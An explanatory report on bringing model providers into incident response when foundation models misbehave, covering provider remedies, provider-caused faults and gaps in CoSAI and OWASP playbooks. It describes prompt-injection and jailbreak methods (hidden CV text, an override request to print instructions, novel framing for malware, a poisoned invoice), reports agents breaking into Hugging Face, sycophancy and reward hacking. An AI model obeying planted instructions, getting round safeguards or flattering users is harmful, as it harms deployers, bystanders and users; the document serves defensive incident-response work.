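# Bringing the model provider into incident response when a foundation model misbehaves

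## What is a foundation-model failure, and who is involved when one happens?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. Most of these companies rent the model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or from an intermediary, and write their own software around it. A deployer is an organisation that runs the model in its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a hospital whose staff use an assistant to summarise referral letters. Laws such as the EU's AI Act define "deployer" and "serious incident" in their own ways. When the model misbehaves, the deployer usually sees the damage first. The provider holds part of the evidence and controls some of the remedies, but its staff may not know that the deployer's system exists.

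In incident response, a foundation-model failure is an event in which a model's output breaks its provider's or deployer's rules, or leads to an action that neither the user nor the deployer wanted. A failure can happen with or without an attacker. The line between a quality problem and an incident is not always clear. An invented reference in a draft memo is a quality problem, but a similar invention in a dosing instruction may well be an incident.

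### Injections, jailbreaks and unexpected tool calls

A language model receives the deployer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched as one continuous text. Providers train their models to prioritize the deployer's instructions, but the training is imperfect, and no hard boundary separates instructions from material the model should only read. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions.

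In a direct injection, the attacker types the text in. For example, a customer tells a retailer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print everything that came before the conversation. The chatbot prints the retailer's confidential instructions, including a staff discount code.

In an indirect injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant adds white text to the white background of a CV, telling any AI system to rank this candidate first. The recruiter doesn't see the text, and when she asks her AI assistant for a shortlist, it puts the applicant at the top.

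A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. For example, a model might refuse a user's request for working malware, but write the code when the user asks for a scene from a novel in which the heroine reads her malware aloud.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are used loosely. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's inputs to bypass safeguards or alter its behaviour, and jailbreaking as circumventing its safety measures. Many jailbreaks fit both definitions, so a responder will probably learn more by asking who the attacker was and whose rules were bypassed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and often bypasses refusal training that the provider built in. In an indirect injection, the user is typically a victim who made a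 reasonable request without knowing that the document contained instructions for the model.

An unexpected tool call is an action that a model takes through connected software and that neither the user nor the deployer intended. For example, an office manager asks an assistant to remove duplicate entries from a shared calendar, and the assistant treats a weekly client meeting as forty duplicates, cancels them all, and notifies every client. No attack was involved in this case, but a prompt injection could have caused the same cancellations. One event can therefore be both an unexpected tool call, which is an outcome, and a prompt injection or jailbreak, which is a cause.

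### How a tool call works

A model on its own can only produce output, not carry out actions such as making a payment. Suppose a firm's accounts department uses an assistant that reads invoices and pays them. Each time it calls the model, the firm's software sends a list of available tools, with the name, description and required fields of each. The payment tool requires a payee, an account number and an amount. Instead of an ordinary reply, the model may then return a structured request, which is a short block of text in a fixed format that names the payment tool and fills in the fields.

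No money has moved at that point. The firm's software reads the block, applies any checks its developers wrote, such as a spending limit or human approval, and instructs the bank using the firm's credentials. It then returns the result to the model as more text, and the model either makes another request or writes its final answer.

Software that runs this loop many times with little supervision turns a model into an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cyber defence (CISA), describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term, or "SI", in place of "artificial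 intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Because the model requests an action and separate software executes it, a failure can start at either step. A payment may go to the wrong account because the model made a wrong request, or because a bug in the firm's software garbled a correct one. Only the second is solely the firm's problem. The split also lets the deployer stop a bad request before it does harm, unless the provider runs the tool on its own servers, as some do with certain tools such as web search or code execution. In that case, the deployer's software can't inspect the call first. Attackers can also plant instructions in the results that tools return. A web page that the model fetches in one round becomes part of its input in the next, including any instructions planted there.

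### Who stands between the model and the harm

In the simplest arrangement, the accounts firm has a single contract, with the model provider, and sends its requests straight to the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel through which one company's software calls another's. The firm can log each request and response. The provider also gives each request an identifier, which the provider's staff can use to find it for as long as they keep the record.

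Many organisations buy the same model through a cloud platform instead. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several providers to Amazon's cloud customers. The deployer then has its account with the platform and gets support from it. Services differ in who operates the servers and whether the model provider can see the traffic, so a deployer cannot assume that the model provider has any record of the call.

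An organisation may also use a foundation model through software it buys, such as a helpdesk system with an assistant built on another company's model. The software vendor holds the account, either with the model provider or with a cloud platform that deals with the provider. The organisation may not know whose model the software uses, or that the vendor has switched models. It seldom has a request identifier to quote, and the provider regards the vendor as the customer.

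With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and a deployer can download them and run the model on machines it owns or rents. The deployer then has all the records, if it kept them, and can stay on one version for as long as it likes. The provider sees none of the traffic and cannot repair copies on other people's computers. It can only publish a better version and warn the users it knows how to reach. Other people also modify and republish open weights, so the deployer may have to work out whose model it is running before it can ask anyone for help.

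These arrangements can be combined, and one company can have several roles. Google both trains models and runs a cloud platform, and a model provider regards an application vendor as a deployer. The difficulty is that knowledge and control are scattered among these companies. Participants in a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 said that model providers, resellers, cloud providers, managed service providers and API platforms may control technical records and the means of repair. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also said the procurement channel can limit access to information during an incident.

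Failures harm people outside the chain, such as the supplier who never received the payment, the clients whose meetings disappeared, and the owner of a server that an agent broke into. These affected outsiders commonly have no contract with any company in the chain and no logs of the model's behaviour, and they may not even know that a model was involved. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to open channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's executive, argued that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed.

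### The ordinary incident-response cycle

Security teams already have a routine for emergencies, and NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is a standard American reference for it. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern (strategy, policy and who has authority to do what), Identify (knowing which systems and risks the organisation has) and Protect (safeguards) are continuous preparation. Detect (finding and analysing a possible attack), Respond (containing the incident, removing its cause and notifying those who need to know) and Recover (restoring systems and operations) make up the response itself. Teams apply lessons from every function as they learn them. The previous edition, from 2012, had a loop of four phases with a review at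 the end, which suited a time when most incidents were narrow and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. In the revision, outside parties, including cloud providers, are also expected to share the work, with their duties set out in a contract.

CoSAI maps the same six functions onto AI systems. Identify includes an inventory of prompts, datasets and model files. Respond includes swapping in a safe model snapshot (a fixed, dated version), throttling the API and revoking leaked keys. Recover includes recreating or retraining the model from a trusted baseline. A deployer that rents its model can revoke its own keys and can select an older snapshot if the provider still offers one, but it cannot retrain the provider's model.

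Containment, which means stopping further harm before the cause is fixed, is also harder with agents. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May workshop pointed out that an agent can reach many tools and connected services. Isolating one machine, a standard early response to an intruder, may not stop the agent from acting elsewhere.

### Attack or malfunction

Nelson and colleagues use the definition of an incident in US federal law: an occurrence that either jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or violates or threatens to violate law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. All their examples involve an attacker, but model failures often don't. At the May workshop, two NIST staff members proposed sorting AI incidents into two categories.

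Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, described two kinds of AI incident. In the first, "AI under attack", an adversary compromises an AI system's security. Their examples include prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data and compromise of the supply chain. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm that results from AI use or failure without such a compromise. Their examples of malfunction are hallucinations, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions, operational failures in high-stakes settings, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing the task that the measure stood for. Their examples of misuse are criminal assistance and a state actor running cyber operations through multiple accounts with an AI provider.

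In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, presented an earlier split of its own, from a 2021 white paper. It divided AI incidents into intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error. Raunak and Cihon instead put deliberate misuse and innocent malfunction together in their second group. Jailbreaks, which their examples do not mention, are hard to place in their scheme. A jailbreak is an adversarial input, which suggests an attack on the AI, but jailbreaking a model to get help with a weapon is also clearly misuse.

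NIST has not adopted the categories as settled guidance. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's 2 November notice about the workshop report, still distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for the rest, with no deadline for either.

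The accounts assistant shows why the boundary is hard to apply in practice. Suppose the firm finds one morning that the assistant has paid €48,000 to an account nobody recognises. The invoice may have carried a line in tiny type telling AI systems that the supplier's bank details had changed to what was really the attacker's account. That is an indirect prompt injection, which belongs under "AI under attack". Alternatively, the invoice may have had no such line but mentioned an old account that the supplier no longer used, and the model filled in that number. That is an operational failure under "misuse or malfunction". Both cases leave the same kind of entry in the payment log, with the same tool and fields and an unfamiliar account number. To tell them apart, the firm needs to know what the model read before it made the request and whether anyone had planted it.

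The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA makes a similar distinction. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions directed by an adversary count as instructed, so a prompt injection is not the primary cause of a control incident, however badly the agent behaves. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. The misread invoice might qualify if the payment also broke a limit the firm had set, but probably would not if it was only a mistake within the assistant's permitted task. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies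 say it may also apply to deployers.

The second part of the federal definition gives a security team some reason to treat the misread invoice as more than a software fault for the developers to fix. Under SP 800-61r3, a payment that violated the firm's security procedures would count as an incident even if no attacker was involved. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of attacks on AI keeps only the first part, about confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same payment could therefore be an incident under NIST's existing guidance but fall outside its proposed category for AI cybersecurity incidents.

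## What can the model provider do that the deploying organisation cannot?

The accounts firm that lost €48,000 can stop its assistant from paying anyone else within minutes, because the firm's own software carries out the payments. But the firm cannot find out whether the same invoice reached other companies, or make the model less likely to act on the next such invoice. The model provider may be able to help with both, because it sees traffic from many customers and controls the model, the filters around it and, when it hosts the model, the servers.

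*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a provider can do after releasing a model. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks, but most of the list suits smaller incidents too. A provider can block particular users, limit how often customers call the model, remove or filter a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. These measures require the provider to control access, so the paper leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Several cases since then give some idea of how fast these measures work.

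### The provider's remedies

Once a deployer sends in the text of an attack, the provider can search its stored traffic for the same text, or close variants, and see which other customers received it. This works only if the provider has kept the records. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company admits that this carries "real costs" with customers, but says that it needs the data to research and mitigate jailbreaks. The statement gives no figure for how quickly Anthropic can trace an attack. A search also misses calls that ran on servers the provider cannot see, and an attacker may escape it by rewording the text.

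Privacy rules can slow the work further. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that internal controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not reported as feedback. A deployer can therefore help by sending the conversation itself, which the provider's engineers might not otherwise be able to read.

Providers can also watch calls as they happen. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that accompanies the release) that it monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour. It also acknowledges that Astra is less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

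Suspending an account works best when the attacker is a direct customer of the provider. Once someone has established whose account it is, the block can take effect at the next call, but the attacker may then open another account or move to an open-weight model. If the attacker is a member of the public using a deployer's chatbot, the provider sees only the deployer's account, and suspending it would cut off every other user. In an indirect injection, the attacker may have no account anywhere in the chain, because the call that pays a false invoice, for example, comes from the victim.

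Updating the safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block the ones that look harmful, is more precise. The provider can retrain them without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such update, made after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In a little over two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and a different technique may still get through.

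Anthropic has promised to respond faster to the most severe jailbreaks, giving the example of one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It proposes to score severity on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. None of these measures a particular deployer's losses, so the accounts firm would be unlikely to get priority for its €48,000 loss.

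When a recent change caused the problem, the provider can restore the earlier model or configuration. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, and completing the rollback took about 24 hours. A rollback does not fix weaknesses that the earlier version also had. A deployer can sometimes select an older model snapshot on its own, but this does not restore an older version of the provider's server software, where some faults lie.

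A provider can quickly withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for all its customers within five hours of receiving a government order in June 2026. Withdrawal stops all misuse of the model through the provider's service, but it also stops all legitimate use.

Retraining is the slowest remedy and the only one that changes how the model itself responds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had since trained Astra, then unreleased, to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect safety restrictions more reliably. Astra reached its first customers in September, so the work took weeks, though the model was already well advanced. In its safety overview for the release, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of them drawn from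 real use. A deployer receives this kind of repair as a new model that it has to test and adopt, and until it does, it is still running a model with the original weakness.

### What only the deployer can do at once

None of these remedies recovers the €48,000 or protects the firm's bank account in the next ten minutes. The firm can disable the payment tool in its own software, which takes one configuration change if the developers built a switch for it.

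The firm should also revoke the credentials that the assistant uses at the bank, because the assistant may have another route to the same account and an attacker may have copied the credentials. The provider cannot revoke them. If it suspended the firm's access to the model, the assistant would stop, but the bank would still accept the credentials from anyone who held them.

Switching to another model usually only requires changing a name in the software's settings, although instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Switching helps when the fault lies in a particular model or service, but it does not remove the poisoned invoice from the inbox, and the replacement model may act on it too.

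The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts most of the emphasis on what the deploying organisation can do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by its technical director for platforms research, David C, advises developers to constrain a system's actions with deterministic code rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading invoices from strangers could not then pay them. He also recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack.

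### When the provider caused the fault

Sometimes a model misbehaves because the provider has changed something, not because of an attack or a fault in the deployer's software. The deployer can then limit the damage but cannot fix the cause. Two companies have published unusually detailed accounts of such faults.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI watched early use for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It began the full rollback on Monday.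 OpenAI does not say what share of users or conversations was affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem because none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It did not announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. A company whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have seen the behaviour change without knowing that OpenAI had updated the model.

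Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 lay in the servers and took longer to find. On 5 August its routing software began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had persistent trouble while others saw none.

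Two more bugs appeared in late August. A misconfiguration introduced on 25 August occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. The other bug was a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, and it could make the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic rolled back the change that had exposed this flaw, for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It confirmed the bug only on Haiku 3.5. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic either bug affected.

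Some customers also had problems with tool calls. The developer Simon Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic acknowledged degraded quality in Claude Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, 56.5 hours in all, including "issues with tool calling" in Claude Code. A security team investigating a strange tool call that week could have spent a long time looking for an attacker.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary negative feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

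The same incident affected the cloud platforms differently. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and neither of the other bugs affected them. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September but finished extending it to its own platform and Vertex AI only by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September. Its status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), had marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. A deployer should probably ask both when a fix will be ready and when it will reach the platform it uses.

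Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The model had less and less memory of the reasons for its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which damaged coding quality, and it removed the instruction four days later.

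Anthropic's API was unaffected this time, but the faults reached its Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. Anthropic had been investigating since early March. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the memory bug from its engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Meanwhile, customers cancelled subscriptions, and some told the company they felt "gaslit" by its responses, as Fortune (2026) reported.

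An ordinary outage is much easier to spot. On 4 March 2026 a scheduling system at OpenAI cut the capacity available to its models, and some API calls failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Failed calls set off alarms, but a model that gives bad answers promptly may not. In both of Anthropic's cases, specific examples from users helped its engineers isolate the fault, so deployers have good reason to report bad answers even when the provider's status page shows nothing wrong.

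### Is it worth calling about a weakness nobody can patch?

A sceptical responder might accept all this for server bugs but see no point in calling the provider about a prompt injection, because there is no patch for it. David C explains that developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by separating commands from data so that the database never confuses the two. A language model has no such separation, so he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that organisations should reduce its likelihood and impact instead. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

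OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic similarly suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

Providers have considerably reduced the success rates of prompt injection attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports results on a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a security firm. Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On this benchmark, a deployer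 that switched from Opus 5 to Sol during an injection incident would make an attacker about ten times more likely to succeed within 15 attempts.

Some of the improvement needed no new model. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker that adapts to what works 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's original safeguards reduced that to 10.7%, and its improved ones to 2.0%. For the newer Opus 4.5, the figures were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. VentureBeat reports a smaller effect for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. These results are the best evidence that a provider can make injections less likely to succeed after a model's release. But a deployer should check that the safeguards tested also cover the service it buys.

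These numbers depend heavily on test conditions. The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the true success rate could still be about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, the success rate was about 0.05% for attacks typed straight into the chat, but averaged 3.77% on Sol for attacks through tools and outside content. The 3.77% average is far below the 20.0% in Anthropic's card, but the two companies used different tests. The providers also choose what to publish. A public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) is some check on this, since researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes took part in the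 study. The competition covered 41 agent scenarios and required attackers to conceal what they had done, which is closer to the invoice case than an obvious attack.

Even a rate of 0.2% is too high for a system that pays strangers. If it held in practice, an assistant that read 10,000 malicious invoices would obey about 20 of them. So the sceptic is right that calling the provider won't fix the vulnerability, and the firm still needs its spending limit and human approval. The call can still help the provider find other victims and give it an example to train its safeguards on. Those benefits go largely to other customers and to the firm later, which may explain why a team handling an emergency would put off the call.

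### When the remedy is the disruption

A provider's actions can also break a deployer's working product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government directive, issued under export-control powers, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a July 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the Department of Commerce as the source. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

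The reason was the jailbreak by the Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

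Customers had almost no notice. Willison (2026), who had already read Anthropic's public statement, still had access at 9:01pm. He ran a script that called the model about once a minute. The calls first failed at 9:59pm, about 3am on Saturday in London, with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 in the error message. A deployer watching Anthropic's website therefore had at least an hour's warning, and at most about four and a half hours.

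The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. For customers who used it through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds, Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

O'Brien and colleagues foresaw much of this in 2023. They recommended that providers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model, and that they define fallback options for downstream users in advance. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the provider limits use for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. Fable 5's customers got no such exemption. The error message named a fallback, but this helped only deployers whose software could switch models and whose instructions worked on Opus 4.8.

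The service had also changed when it returned. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A deployer that had tested its coding agent on Fable 5 in June could find Opus 4.8 handling some of the agent's requests in July.

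## Why do incident playbooks rarely name the model provider?

A playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in what order, in a given kind of incident. Published guidance on AI incidents mentions the model provider mostly in its advice on preparation and contracts, and tends to leave the provider out of the steps responders follow once an attack is under way.

Two guides written specifically for AI incidents show this: the framework from CoSAI, the industry coalition, and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, wrote its guide for security staff who may know little about generative AI.

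### What the guides tell a responder to do

CoSAI offers a sample responsibility matrix for deployers to adapt. It covers declaring the incident, investigating it, taking the model offline, communicating with outsiders, and writing the report afterwards. For each activity, the matrix shows who is accountable, who does the work, and whom to consult or inform. Its four roles are all within the deployer's own organisation: the incident commander, the AI engineer, legal and compliance, and communications.

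CoSAI also supplies sample playbooks in a format that security software can run. The prompt injection playbook first scans user inputs, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack text. If a user typed the attack, the playbook suspends the session and sends it for human review. If the attack came from retrieved content, it filters or removes that content. If the attack was in the agent's own settings, it takes the agent offline. In every case, the playbook then alerts the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks), logs the incident and ends.

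The poisoned invoice at the accounts firm would probably count as retrieved content. The firm would remove it, tell its own security staff and close the case. The model provider would never receive the text of the attack, so it could not search for other customers who had received the same invoice.

None of CoSAI's six sample playbooks has a step for contacting the model provider. Only one, for stolen cloud credentials, involves contacting anyone outside the organisation. It includes notifying regulators and affected customers, but has no step for contacting the cloud company.

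Yet the same document recommends that deployers define rules for "disclosure and response involving model vendors", with OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. It also says that contracts must define model providers' roles in incidents, and that incident reporting will often require responsible disclosure to AI providers. A deployer that copied only the sample playbook would therefore miss the document's advice to plan for contact with its provider.

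In its advice on preparation, OWASP lists AI model providers first among external stakeholders and tells deployers to record contacts at these providers in advance. Each entry should include a name, job title, department, two phone numbers, an email address, a secure way to communicate and a backup person. OWASP's example responsibility chart also has a row for an external vendor, whose job is to release patches, support disclosure and re-establish trust.

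OWASP's chapter on attacks against AI systems, which covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, no longer mentions the model provider and has no step for notifying it. The chapter advises quarantining suspicious sessions, throttling accounts, restricting access and warning users to contain an attack. It then advises checking the model's files for tampering, cleaning its training data and retraining it to remove the cause. Afterwards, it advises sharing anonymised findings with industry information-sharing groups, OWASP or MITRE (a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques) where applicable.

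OWASP's chapter on supply-chain attacks does include contacting the vendor. These attacks tamper with a model, dataset or software package before the victim receives it. During containment, a team that gets its model through an API should cut the connection and replace its access keys. Once the immediate threat is over, the team should confirm with the vendor that a secure version is available and ask for a written closure statement.

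A further chapter covers attacks "originating from or targeting" third-party model providers. It deals mainly with models poisoned or backdoored during development. The accounts firm would have little reason to open this chapter, because nobody has attacked its provider.

| Guidance | Is the model provider a contact? | Stage | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI: policy recommendations | Yes, under rules the deployer writes | Preparation | AI incidents generally |
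| CoSAI: sample responsibility matrix | No, all four roles are internal | Declaration to final report | AI incidents generally |
| CoSAI: six sample playbooks | No | None | Data and memory poisoning, prompt injection, stolen cloud credentials |
| OWASP: preparation | Yes, with phone numbers and a backup | Preparation | AI incidents generally |
| OWASP: attacks on AI systems | No | None | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning, data theft |
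| OWASP: attacks on supply chains | Yes, as a vendor | After containment | Tampered models, data and packages |

The claim in this section's title holds for the sample procedures that CoSAI and OWASP offer, but these are only two guides. The resources that Raunak and Cihon listed for NIST's May 2026 workshop also include In-Q-Tel's guidebook for practitioners and an approach book from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Organisations seldom publish their own playbooks, which may well name a provider, so we can't infer from the two guides what security teams have written for themselves.

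### Who owes what under CoSAI's responsibility framework

CoSAI returned to the subject seven months later in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers, from business use at the top to the model provider at the bottom, and tries to give each component exactly one accountable party. According to CoSAI, when an incident crosses several layers and nobody has assigned the work, triage stalls and the companies blame one another. CoSAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

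Its main example is a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for protections such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
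- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and maintaining incident response procedures.

This division helps people decide afterwards which control failed and who should repair it. It is less useful while the chatbot is still leaking data, because it gives the model provider nothing to do then. The model provider must build, test and document the model, and publish information about versions and vulnerabilities. The platform provider must notify customers of incidents and define service levels (promised standards, such as a maximum response time) that limit how much it adds to any delay.

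CoSAI's sample requirements for vendors follow the same pattern. A deployer should ask a model provider for documents about the model and its training data, results of bias and security tests, and a list of software components. The model provider's entry contains no service level for incidents. That item appears in the entry for cloud platforms, along with an independent security audit and a summary of penetration tests. Companies that sell finished AI software should supply whichever of these items apply to their product.

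CoSAI's definition of a platform provider includes "model API services", which narrows this gap. A company such as OpenAI is both a platform provider and a model provider when it sells access through its own API, so a direct customer could use the framework to ask it for incident service levels. A customer that reaches a model through Amazon Bedrock would ask Amazon instead. Amazon can promise to answer quickly, but it cannot retrain another company's model, and the framework does not suggest a similar promise from the company that can.

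The framework's appendix on incident response offers a prompt rather than a worked procedure. Deployers paste the prompt and the framework into a language model to ask who owns detection, containment, eradication and lessons learned after an injection, so two deployers could get different answers. The implementation plan is more concrete, with deployers updating vendor contracts in the first month, writing incident playbooks in the second and testing coordination with vendors in the third. That test would probably show a deployer whether its model provider responds.

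### Possible reasons for the omission

CoSAI and OWASP do not set out to explain why their attack procedures omit the provider. The features of their guides discussed below are documented, but that these features led to the omission is mostly inference, and some of the inferences are much better supported than others.

The CoSAI and OWASP guides both build on older procedures for computer intrusions. CoSAI follows the functions in NIST's SP 800-61r3, while OWASP generally follows NIST's incident lifecycle and presents its guide as a complement to existing processes. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* tells customers to keep following Amazon's general security incident guide and adds seven elements for generative AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the NIST publication back to a 1991 document and describes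 the current revision as guidance for cybersecurity incidents.

This inheritance is documented, but it only partly explains the omission. SP 800-61r3 treats incident response as work shared with suppliers, so an author who followed it closely would have had good reason to include them. The older habit of leaving suppliers out seems to survive in the sample procedures instead. CoSAI's playbook for stolen cloud credentials omits the cloud company just as its injection playbook omits the model provider, which suggests that the omission isn't specific to AI.

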